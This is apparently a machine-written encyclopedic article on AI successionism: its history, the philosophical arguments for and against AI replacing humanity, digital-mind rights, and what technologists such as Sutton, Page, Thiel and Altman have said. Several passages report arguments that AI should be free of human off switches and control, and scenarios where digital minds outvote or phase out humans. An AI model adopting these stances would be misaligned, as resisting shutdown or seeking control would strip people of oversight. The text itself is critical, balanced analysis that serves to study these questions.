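# Views on whether AI should succeed humanity, and the political divisions they create

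## What it would mean for AI to succeed humanity

AI succession is the prospect of artificial intelligence replacing humanity as the leading form of life. Successionism is the view that this may or should happen, even if humans die out. Some technologists and philosophers hold this view, including some who work at the companies building the most capable AI. The opposing position, human control, is that people should keep the final say over governments, the economy and AI itself. Most of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Much of it also depends on whether digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, can exist.

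People who talk about AI "taking over" often have different futures in mind. One may be picturing software that runs the tax office, while another is picturing human extinction. They can't have a productive argument until they settle which future they mean, and whether they are predicting it, tolerating it or hoping for it.

### Five outcomes

AI can remain a tool under human control. Suppose a health ministry has an AI system draft the hospital budget. The minister reads the draft, throws out half of it and can switch the system off. The system may be far cleverer than the minister, but it is still a tool because a human can overrule it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, defending this outcome in September 2025 before an audience that mostly wanted a different one. Some people on the other side object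 to the off switch. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, quotes Richard Sutton, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

In *After Life*, Hans Moravec (1989), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, vividly describes how humans could merge with machines. He imagines a patient lying awake on an operating table, with a robot surgeon's hand resting on the exposed brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres of tissue, and the surgeon writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch from the tissue to the program, and keeps testing until satisfied that nothing feels different. Then the program takes over permanently, the surgeon removes the redundant cells, and the hand moves slightly deeper to repeat the process. Once the skull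 is empty, the old body dies and the patient wakes up in a new one, with a control for the speed of thought.

Whether anyone would survive this operation is an open philosophical question. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, points out that a program can run in two copies while a person cannot be in two places at once, and cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who regards uploading a mind as a very expensive form of suicide. If Pigliucci is right, Moravec's merger would replace the people who consent to it.

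There is also a practical objection to merging as a way for humans to keep up with AI. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, uses the example of chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone. Now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time anyone can perform Moravec's kind of surgery, a human component will no longer be an advantage. This objection doesn't apply to someone who would like to merge for its own sake.

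In a handover, people give AI systems the power to make society's main decisions, deliberately or bit by bit, and live on. In his 1863 letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, the English writer Samuel Butler imagined this as domestication. Machines would rule, and humans would be to them what dogs and horses are to us, kindly treated and probably better off than in the wild. A handover can happen without a rebellion. For example, a minister might go on signing hospital budgets drafted by AI for years after the last person in the building who could check them had retired. Butler wrote that people are already in servitude if they object that they can no longer do without the machines.

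Gradual replacement goes further because humans may disappear, though nobody kills them. In Alexander's version, AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while, and some of them merge. The AIs and cyborgs then leave to settle the galaxy. Ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they enjoy robots' company more than each other's. The successors have art, political squabbles and monuments to the great robots of the past.

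Alexander compares this with a story of violent extinction. The killer is a "paperclip maximizer", a stock example in AI safety of a powerful system with one trivial goal. No part of it is conscious. It kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, destroying even the records of human history because they are made of usable atoms.

Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who claims to oppose human extinction may oppose only final extinction, and may be content for humans to die out as long as machines go on to spread through space. The paperclip story is harder to classify, because the paperclip-making machinery outlives humanity but few people would call it a successor. Alexander would look for consciousness, separate individuals and an interest in art and philosophy,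 and any successionist also needs to explain what would count as a successor.

### Expecting, tolerating and wanting

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British scientist J. D. Bernal identified the other source of confusion. He distinguished "the future of desire and the future of fate" and complained that human reason had never learnt to separate them. Expecting an outcome means predicting it, tolerating it means judging that it would be acceptable, and wanting it means having a reason to bring it about. A person can hold any one of these attitudes without holding the others. Butler, for example, wrote that no philosophical mind could doubt the eventual supremacy of machines, and in the next paragraph he called for the destruction of every machine on Earth.

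People who would accept AI replacing humanity often attach a condition. Sutton, quoted in Landymore, said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. A researcher from a major AI company was less guarded, telling the reporter from Vox that extinction was acceptable "on the cosmic level" because AI systems had learnt from human text and something of the human spirit would live on in them. Both remarks accept succession without wishing for it, but Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the symposium where Carson spoke, does wish for it. His term "worthy successor" means an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer that it run the government and decide the future of life.

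The most common mistake is to treat a forecast as a recommendation. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying both that succession is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it. The second claim does not follow from the first, because an inevitable outcome can still be worth delaying, as when doctors treat patients who will all eventually die. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that this reasoning may still prove popular because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and an ideology that presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. This hypothesis about why such beliefs might spread leaves open whether they are true.

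People can also change what they expect to happen without changing what they want. Arena's *the silicon man* interprets a 2025 post by Elon Musk about digital superintelligence as a sign that he had given up after more than a decade of trying to keep the future human. One post is weak evidence of what Musk believed, and even on this reading he had stopped believing he could win, which is different from wanting AI to succeed humanity.

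A person's attitude toward succession also depends on what replaces humanity and how. Alexander could accept replacement by the right kind of AI, and would be most willing to give way to one that did not use force. But he would want humans to fight off a fleet of equally admirable aliens who came to kill us and take Earth's resources. A yes-or-no question about whether AI should replace humanity cannot capture this view.

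### Four movements and where they part

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to alter and enhance themselves while keeping some continuity with present humanity. Its adherents disagree about how much people can give up. The investor Peter Thiel wants people to be able to change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies, but he does not want to become software. Torres quotes him as saying, "I'd rather have my body." Moravec was not attached to the human body. He thought a genetically engineered superhuman would be a second-rate robot, which only "human chauvinists" could prefer.

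In this debate, posthumanism is the hope for descendants, biological or digital, that move beyond humanity. Transhumanists usually hope to be part of that future themselves. Posthumanists don't require this, and successionists can accept an heir that was never human. A posthumanist who hopes those descendants will be AI systems is also a successionist. Vox's reporter met transhumanists and posthumanists at Faggella's symposium, and not all of the guests accepted the label "successionist".

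Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is chiefly about speed. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon begins with thermodynamics, arguing that life arose because matter driven out of equilibrium rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings and preserve itself. He treats the universe as already moving toward greater intelligence, and concludes that people should help by building advanced AI as fast as possible. Like Sutton, he leaps from what the universe tends to do to what people ought to do.

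Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and a website promoting the movement professed no affinity for biological humans. This indifference is closer to tolerating replacement by AI than to wanting it. In *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript on the site diyhpl.us, Verdon admitted to a "posthumanist/transhumanist bent" but described the movement's origins mostly as a reaction against AI safety advocates and others who, in his view, held civilisation back. So a person could adopt the label out of impatience with regulators without ever having thought about succession.

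A successionist who would accept only a conscious and admirable successor might want AI development to go slowly, to avoid mistakenly building an AI that pursues only a trivial goal, such as making paperclips. Alexander argues that a successor worth having will not appear by default, and that the work needed to make one is the same work that would let people trust an AI with decisions about humanity's fate.

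### From Butler's letter to the Napa Valley quarrel

Butler obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter under the name Cellarius. In it he applied evolution to machinery, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. He answered the question of who would succeed man as master of the Earth by saying that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He described these successors as morally better than us, free of greed, jealousy and guilt, so the idea of a worthy successor is much older than Faggella's name for it. The two races would stay together for the time being because machines still needed people to make more machines. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, since he also looked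 forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines".

The successors Bernal imagined were altered humans. He expected scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, to colonise space and mechanise their bodies, and he put the chance of something like this at about even. The rest of humanity might keep the Earth as a "human zoo", so well managed that the inhabitants would never notice. If there was no room for both, Bernal wrote, the better organised beings would have to reduce the numbers of the others. He saw serious obstacles in scientists' solidarity with other people and in science's need to recruit talent from the whole population. He thought both would weaken with time, most easily in a secure Soviet state whose scientific institutions gradually became the government, so hopes of leaving humanity behind did not begin on the libertarian right.

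Moravec proposed that humanity's successors would be machines and gave a timetable for their arrival. *Mind Children* (1988) describes a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec argued that machines would displace humans by taking over the transmission of culture. Knowledge once needed human brains to carry it from one generation to the next, but machines that can maintain, copy and improve themselves could pass it on without human biology.

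Moravec based his dates on the human retina, which sends about a million signals ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to reproduce each signal, or a billion instructions per second in total. Moravec multiplied this by 10,000 to scale up from the retina to the whole brain and got 10 trillion instructions per second. Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, and on that trend a supercomputer would match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. The dates were rough, because the factor of 10,000 was a compromise between the brain-to-retina ratios for neuron count and volume, which are very different, but they put succession within his readers' lifetimes.

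Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, took up this line of thought. In July 2015 he and Musk, friends for more than a decade, argued about it late into the night at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and said the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. Musk kept asking how Page could be sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Page called him a "specieist" (normally spelt "speciesist"), meaning someone who gives a being's interests more or less weight only because of its species.

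Other accounts describe Page's position rather differently. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with two of the guests, reports that he predicted humans would merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk's own version is the harshest. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Tegmark's account deserves the most weight because he heard the argument and published his recollection about two years later, though as a campaigner for AI safety he was hardly neutral. His account shows that Page wanted digital life to flourish, but not that he was indifferent to humans being killed. The date is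 also uncertain, since Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a party in 2013. The two men may well have argued more than once.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk told the court OpenAI exists because of that insult. According to Metz and colleagues, he was also motivated by anger at losing DeepMind, an AI laboratory in which he had invested, when Google bought it.

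### How the question became political

People debated this for a century and a half without having to settle it. Once the leading AI companies began to say that superintelligence was near, it seemed that a handful of firms might bring about succession within a few election cycles, though voters had not been consulted.

Very few people have the skill to build frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, so their private beliefs about humanity's future matter more than most people's. Vox reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, along with people from think tanks that shape federal AI policy. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Carson attended too. But in Qureshi's summary of a 2026 podcast interview, the guest worries that safety policy is hard to advance when prominent people cannot agree that humans should stay in control.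 Policies meant to keep AI under control usually treat loss of control as an accident that everyone wants to avoid. A developer who would tolerate that loss, or hopes for it, has less reason to spend money on preventing it or to stop work if others call for a pause.

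## The arguments for and against letting AI replace humans

People who would let AI replace humanity usually make one or more of four arguments: AI could live better lives than humans do, AI is humanity's offspring, replacement is coming anyway, and preferring humans is a prejudice. These arguments support different conclusions. The argument about better lives supports only a successor that can feel, while the argument from inevitability applies equally to a machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips.

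### Better lives

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives a careful version of the welfare argument. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness, and that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, and a designed mind need not share them.

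Shiller then defends what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. He starts from a claim most people accept, that it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own economic gain. Yet a different policy would change who met whom and which children were born, so many of the people who suffer in the hotter world would not otherwise have existed, and the policy didn't make them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, Shiller argues, it must be because we chose a future with less well-being than we could have. He concludes that passing up a chance to create happier beings would be wrong for the same reason.

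His last premise is that resources are scarce, and that the land, energy and raw materials that keep humans alive could instead support artificial minds with better lives. Shiller concludes that, once such minds are possible, the "good and decent thing" for humanity is to arrange its own extinction. He rules out killing and coercion. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He also accepts that people may have a right to keep having children. This makes the plan hard to complete, because a single community that used this right would keep the species going.

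Shiller answers several objections. If struggle makes a life worthwhile, designers could build minds that struggle, and humans are unlikely to have the ideal amount of misery already. Medicine might improve humans instead, but healthy humans still need food and space. If variety matters, artificial minds could be more varied than people, and a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species. He comes close in that last reply to recommending a tiny human population instead of none.

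The political philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) gives a reason to resist replacement even if all of Shiller's replies succeed. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing because it is that particular thing, and not only because of how much value it contains. For example, a museum curator who agreed to burn a good painting to obtain a slightly better one would be valuing the painting only for its beauty. Shiller challenges his critics to name something valuable in humans that a successor could not also have, but on Cohen's view they don't need to, because even a perfect duplicate would not make up for destroying the original.

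A successionist can reply that Cohen's conservatism was not absolute. He allowed that a large enough improvement might justify a loss, and Shiller's possible utopia would be a large improvement. So Cohen's view makes replacement harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, go further, arguing that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value. They would build artificial successors only if something like climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe humanity out.

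Another objection is to judging outcomes by total welfare alone. *Eigenism* (2026) imagines a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are only just worth living. If only total welfare counts, a large enough population of them would be better than human civilisation. *Eigenism* avoids this conclusion by treating nearly identical minds as sharing the credit for what they have in common, so copying a mind adds little value. This weakens the case for creating vast numbers of duplicates, but Shiller proposes creating varied minds with excellent lives.

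In his case for a worthy successor, Daniel Faggella values both happiness and what he calls "potentia". The commentator David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes this to mean something like the spark of life. On this view, a greater mind could have powers and experiences that humans can't imagine, and humans have a duty to create it and then step aside. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Faggella as an example of successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction.

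Faggella's argument has a problem that Shiller's avoids. If a successor's goods are beyond human understanding, nobody can check that they are good. Shiller's successors fall in love and write novels, so humans can recognise what is good about their lives. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) disputes the claim that posthumans would be better off, which he considers the only morally compelling reason for becoming posthuman.

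### What if the successor feels nothing?

The welfare argument fails if the successor isn't conscious. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, thinks a universe without consciousness might be a total loss. He hopes that anything intelligent enough to outcompete humans would have to be conscious, but he can also imagine that only a few kinds of information processing produce consciousness. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them.

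Shiller doesn't try to settle this, but he sketches an argument in a footnote. We attribute experiences to other animals when they behave as we do because of similar mental processes, and we should treat artificial minds the same way. The argument works best for a faithful simulation of a brain. It is weaker for a system that has learnt to write like a person from human writing, because the similar behaviour may have a different cause.

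An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on the chance that the successor is conscious. Suppose that humans would enjoy 100 units of welfare if they kept the Earth. A successor using the same resources would enjoy 1,000 units if it were conscious and none if it were not. At a 5 per cent chance of consciousness, the successor's expected welfare is 50 units, so humans should stay. The two futures are equal at 10 per cent, and at 50 per cent the successor's expected welfare is five times that of humans. The table also shows a successor with a thousand times as much welfare as humans.

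| Chance that the successor is conscious | Expected welfare if it could have 10 times ours | Expected welfare if it could have 1,000 times ours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 50,000 |
| 90% | 900 | 90,000 |

In the right-hand column, even a 1 per cent chance outweighs humanity's 100 units. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) reasons this way in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. The blogger concludes that nearly all expected future welfare is digital, even for someone who doubts that computers can feel. But people who let tiny probabilities of huge rewards decide everything are easy to exploit, because a stranger could get their money by promising a quadrillion happy lives in return.

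Consciousness doesn't guarantee happiness either. Suppose the tenfold successor has a 50 per cent chance of being conscious. If it is conscious, it has a 60 per cent chance of enjoying 1,000 units of welfare and a 40 per cent chance of suffering at minus 1,000. The possibility of suffering lowers its expected welfare from 500 units to 100, which is no better than keeping humans.

It may also be better to wait. With no risk of suffering and a 50 per cent chance that the successor is conscious, replacing humans now is worth an average of 500 units of welfare. Suppose that waiting would reveal whether the successor was conscious, but would reduce whatever welfare followed by 1 per cent. Humans would then be replaced only if the successor was conscious, which would produce 1,000 units, and would otherwise remain and keep their own 100. The average, after the 1 per cent reduction, is about 545.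 So even someone with no special loyalty to humans should wait, provided that research can eventually establish whether the successor is conscious.

A woman who cares more about humans than about other minds might count each unit of human welfare as twenty. The human future would then be worth 2,000 to her, and she would reject the tenfold successor even if she were certain that it was conscious. But she would accept the thousandfold successor if the chance that it was conscious were above 2 per cent. If her partiality only multiplies the value of human welfare by a fixed number, a successor with enough welfare can always outweigh it.

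Most people's partiality comes from obligations that don't depend on a calculation of total welfare. A mother who spends her savings on her son's operation can agree that the same money would have saved ten other children, and she might well make the same choice if it would have saved a hundred. Someone with this kind of concern for humanity can accept every figure in the table and still refuse to let AI replace humans.

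Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans could keep the solar system while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the cosmos. If a million similar solar systems were within reach, leaving this one to humans would take up only a millionth of the resources. A strict welfare maximiser would still want AIs to have that millionth, but for everyone else, the welfare argument is a better reason to fill distant space with happy AIs than to remove people from Earth.

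### Parents and children

In the argument from descent, AI is humanity's child because humans make it and teach it much of what it knows. Defenders of the argument say that passing on a culture makes someone a parent, whatever the child is made of. They add that good parents let their children grow beyond them and don't keep the power to shut them off, so humans should let AI go free and, in time, inherit the world. Hans Moravec's phrase "mind children" expresses the same idea. The economist Robin Hanson, who also regards AIs as our descendants, has argued that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future, since every generation's descendants come to hold values that would have dismayed it.

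A 2015 commentary from New Hampshire Public Radio argues for taking the comparison seriously. It says that machines capable of having values would also have needs and interests of their own and be valuable in their own right, whereas teaching our values to machines that can't have any is just a matter of making safe appliances. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that having such offspring could make human lives more meaningful, partly because it matters to people that human-like lives go on after they die.

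Danaher's argument is a reason to have artificial children, but not for humanity to die out, since children can usually flourish without that happening to their parents. This is the main weakness of the argument from descent. Kinship could entitle AI to care, an education and eventually its freedom, but not to displace humans who are still alive. Developers also have more control over what an AI will want than parents have over what their children will want, so a company that trains a system to maximise sales can't excuse the system's behaviour the way parents might excuse a teenager's.

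Hanson's point about changing values is harder to answer. Over a million years, biological descendants might become as strange to us as any AI. Bentham's Bulldog adds that permanently fixing today's values would be as frightening as if the ancient Egyptians had fixed theirs. This is a good reason not to insist that our descendants agree with us, but it doesn't justify being indifferent to their values. People who expect their grandchildren to disagree with them still try to bring them up well.

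The comparison with children also creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep AI under control. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if we create AIs whose interests matter morally, it will be extremely hard to keep humanity safe without mistreating them. For example, an off switch that protects people might also threaten such an AI with death.

### Replacement will come anyway

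According to the argument from inevitability, humanity should welcome its replacement because nobody can stop superintelligence from arriving, humans won't be able to keep control of something so much more capable, and resisting what can't be prevented is pointless. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. He expected AI to rule over humans permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he was more afraid that everyone would die.

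Some of this reasoning is sound. Shapiro, who used to believe in succession and now rejects it, points out that no law of science or engineering keeps humans superior to machines. But a machine can surpass people without ruling them, because people decide whether to build it, what to connect it to and what powers to give it. The laboratory employee was predicting the result of work he and his colleagues were doing. If enough of them believed that nobody could stop it, their belief would help make it unstoppable.

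Even if AI were certain to replace humans, that would not be a reason to welcome it, and the timing would still matter. A delay of a thousand years would allow about forty more generations of people to live.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that if AIs will probably end up making the important decisions, people should use their limited influence to choose which AIs those are. The blogger would hand these decisions only to AIs that had shown good judgement in lesser ones, could change their minds for good reasons and gave strong evidence that they weren't scheming. This is a reason to prepare for a handover, and someone who would much rather avoid one could accept it.

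### The charge of speciesism

The argument from speciesism compares species with race and sex. It is prejudice to give a person's interests less weight because of their race, and whether a mind is human seems equally irrelevant to how much its pain matters. A conscious AI would have interests too. If it is wrong to give them less weight just because the AI isn't human, it seems wrong to reserve the future for humans. Shiller warns that attachment to our own species may be a bias like attachment to our own sex or race.

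This argument doesn't by itself justify replacing humans. If a human and a conscious AI deserve equal consideration, then eliminating humans to make room for AI is as objectionable as the reverse. To conclude that humans should go, a successionist also has to claim that AI would use the resources better. Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans, but a person with no such preference could still object to humans being killed.

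The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice*, a 2006 essay. He thought that humans matter more to humans, but not from the point of view of the universe, because he didn't think the universe had one. He also thought that comparing this preference to racism was misleading. Racists usually justify themselves with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "she's a human being" is a reason to help someone that needs no further support. Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that this part of the universe would be better without us. He thought the question left for us would then be which side we were on.

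A critic can reply that racists ask the same question. Someone who gave up every false belief about other races, and simply professed loyalty to his own, would still be wrong to deny other people their rights. So Williams can't mean that loyalty excuses everything. But people can be entitled to refuse their own replacement even if loyalty excuses very little. Alexander thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He relies on basic rights to life, liberty and property, which would protect people even against a superior species.

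Partiality has limits. A father may rescue his own daughter from a fire before his neighbour's, but he may not set fire to the neighbour's house to keep his daughter warm. Similarly, partiality towards humans could justify refusing to die out for the sake of AI, but it would be a much weaker justification for creating billions of conscious AIs and forcing them to work.

### The successor people imagine and the one they build

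Shiller assumes that designers can choose their successors' traits. Developers of current AI have less control. They train a system on text and tasks, then test it to find out what they have made. Alexander suspects that human music is a by-product of how our brains work, and that much art comes from showing off. A system trained relentlessly for some other purpose might have neither music nor art, and might not even consist of separate individuals.

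*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* revisits a 2018 post in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when it would be good for an unaligned AI to flourish. An aligned AI, in his sense, tries to do what people want it to do, and an unaligned one pursues aims of its own. Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. This is a demanding standard, because if aligned AI scores 100 and extinction scores zero, the gamble is worth 90 and a good successor has to score more than that.

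Christiano distinguished whether an AI's welfare matters from whether the world would be good if the AI got what it wanted, two questions that sympathetic people tend to confuse. A tyrant's suffering matters, but that doesn't mean he should rule. Christiano thought that people who compare AIs with children could just as reasonably compare them with corporations, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. He also worried that companies would learn to make AIs that seem lovable, and that anyone who doubted such an AI's worth would then look like a monster.

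But Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs might have value. He imagined simulating evolution until a civilisation appeared inside the computer, testing whether its members were kind, and then handing them the real world. He considered this plan hopelessly impractical, but it suggests that a good successor might be one that arose in much the same way as we did, since it is hard to say why such a civilisation's future should matter less than ours. He tentatively guessed that choosing a good successor could recover a quarter of the value lost by failing to align AI, though he thought further reflection might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

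Responding to Christiano, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that pessimists often picture the paperclip maximiser, a stereotype that may be a poor guide to the AIs people will build. The evidence for what pessimists picture includes a Twitter poll, which is weak support. An AI could also be far more interesting than a paperclip maximiser and still be a poor replacement for humanity.

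Christiano saw a good successor as a fallback. He still preferred aligned AI to even a promising unaligned successor, because it would let people keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice. In the *Joe Carlsmith* episode of Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, the guest expresses a similar view, proposing that the successor should be a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

### How humanity might choose its own replacement

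Lucius Caviola, who researches the ethics and psychology of digital minds, describes how humans could be displaced without AIs rebelling or humans deciding to die out. He distinguishes AIs that are content to serve, and wouldn't mind being owned or switched off, from AIs that want to run their own lives. The second kind would object to being owned or switched off, and might demand wages and a vote.

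People might create self-determining minds for several reasons. A customer who pays for a digital friend may want one whose friendship is more than obedience. A widow may want a copy of her husband that has his stubbornness as well as his voice. Some people may think it degrading to design a mind that enjoys servitude. Once such minds exist, people who believe they are conscious may feel obliged to free them. A court could also extend existing rights to them before any parliament has debated the matter.

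Copying could then change who holds power. In a country with 10 million human voters, 100,000 digital citizens with the vote could become a majority in seven years. If each of them, and each new copy, made one copy a year, there would be 12.8 million by then, enough to outvote all the humans. They might still not be rich, because cheap copying could push their wages down to the cost of the computers that run them.

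Digital minds might decide to phase humans out even if they shared our values. Caviola asks how people would treat a group of humans if it cost a trillion dollars to give the group good lives. People might spend a great deal on the group but eventually let it dwindle. Digital minds that could live happily on a tiny fraction of what a human uses might regard us in the same way. But they might keep us out of gratitude to their ancestors, out of respect for the law, or because supporting us would take almost none of their resources. Caviola is very unsure how likely any of this is. The danger is also fairly easy to see, so people might refuse to grant digital minds the rights that would create it.

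The blogger Bentham's Bulldog recommends something close to what Caviola describes. Giving digital minds political rights would eventually let them make nearly all decisions, which the blogger considers fully consistent with the liberal tradition. The blogger argues that people already hand power to elected representatives, and that billions of digital beings might benefit for every human who lost influence.

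But a permanent human minority could not vote out a digital majority the way voters can dismiss their representatives. Most of the billions of beneficiaries also don't exist yet, and deciding not to create a conscious being takes nothing away from anyone, although denying the vote to one that exists may wrong it. Human consent is therefore most needed for the decision whether to make self-determining minds at all, which a company could end up making in order to sell a new companion app.

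Shiller's condition that nobody be forced doesn't solve this problem. In Caviola's story, people might agree to every step, from buying the first digital friend to passing the voting law, without ever agreeing to be replaced. Caviola tentatively proposes giving digital minds their own self-governing jurisdictions while humans keep exclusive political control of Earth. The arrangement would last only as long as the more powerful side respected the border. Caviola compares humans to a small, peaceful nation that spends trillions of dollars on each citizen while its neighbours have urgent uses for the money. Some neighbours would think they were justified in taking it.

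## What technologists say in public and in private

The fullest arguments for replacing humanity come from philosophers and bloggers rather than the people who build AI, whose views are harder to find out. A few well-known technologists have spoken on the record, and several reporters have described what others say anonymously. Both kinds of evidence are easy to misread, because someone who talks about the end of humanity may be predicting it, indifferent to it or hoping for it.

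### On the record

Richard Sutton explained his views to the author David A. Price for a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay. Price had assumed that people in AI were either optimists who expected to keep it aligned with human interests or pessimists who wanted to halt it. He then met a third type, who asked what the big deal was, and called them the "cheerful apocalyptics". According to Landymore, Sutton told Price that nothing about humankind is sacred, that most species die out, and that people might not always be the most interesting part of the universe.

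Sutton said it would be OK for humans to go if they were holding the universe back, but he didn't say that they are. This commits him only to tolerating replacement in a case that may never arise. His comparison of AI with children commits him to more, because it implies that AI should grow up free of human control whether or not humans are holding the universe back. Neither remark is a wish for people to die, yet Landymore's headline describes top industry figures as "secretly hoping" for the end of humankind. Sutton was talking to a national newspaper, and Landymore notes in the article that Sutton neither runs a big technology company nor designs its models.

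Daniel Faggella wants humanity to have a successor. He told Price that opposable thumbs would not remain the centre of all moral value until the heat death of the universe. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a post in which he called "dumb apes forever" a terrible ending for life on Earth.

Peter Thiel's reputation as a successionist rests largely on his hesitation in a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. In the exchange, which Torres reproduces, Douthat mentioned people in AI who hoped to create a successor species or merge with machines, and asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", then said he didn't know and that many other questions were implicit in that one. Douthat asked more bluntly whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes.

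Thiel wants people to be able to change their whole bodies, which gives him an obvious reason to hesitate over what counts as the human race. He may also have had darker doubts, but we can't tell from the transcript, and he did answer yes. Torres still classes him as a "pro-extinctionist", because immortal, radically altered people would be a new species that supplanted ours. That conclusion depends on where Torres draws the boundary of our species. Torres also accepts that Thiel doesn't seem to favour replacing people with separate AI systems.

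Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made statements over the years that support opposite readings of his views. In his short 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argued that people and machines were already merging, because phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He thought this probably could not be stopped. He expected two species that both want to dominate the planet to come into conflict, so he thought they would do better as one team. Humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or they could work out how to merge successfully. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to the main system.) He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

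In 2017, Altman expected machines to surpass unaided humans, and he presented fading away as the outcome to avoid. Torres nevertheless calls him a pro-extinctionist in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. Torres argues that a true merge with machines, Altman's best case, would require uploading human minds to computers. Uploaded people would have no bodies and would belong to a different species, so if everyone were uploaded, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct.

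Altman's essay says a merge could take many forms, including electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot, and doesn't single out uploading. Torres has better evidence from other sources that uploading appeals to Altman personally. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and he later signed up with Nectome, a company that planned to preserve customers' brains for uploading. But Torres also says Altman believes that people who decline to merge will be enslaved. Altman argued for merging on the grounds that any future without it would have conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He didn't say what would happen to people who refused while others merged.

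Altman's later statements put more weight on human control. In June 2025 he still wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. On 1 May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, says the post contradicts Altman's 2017 essay. But Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reports the post as a response to fears about layoffs, and a promise about jobs can't contradict the essay's prediction about the species.

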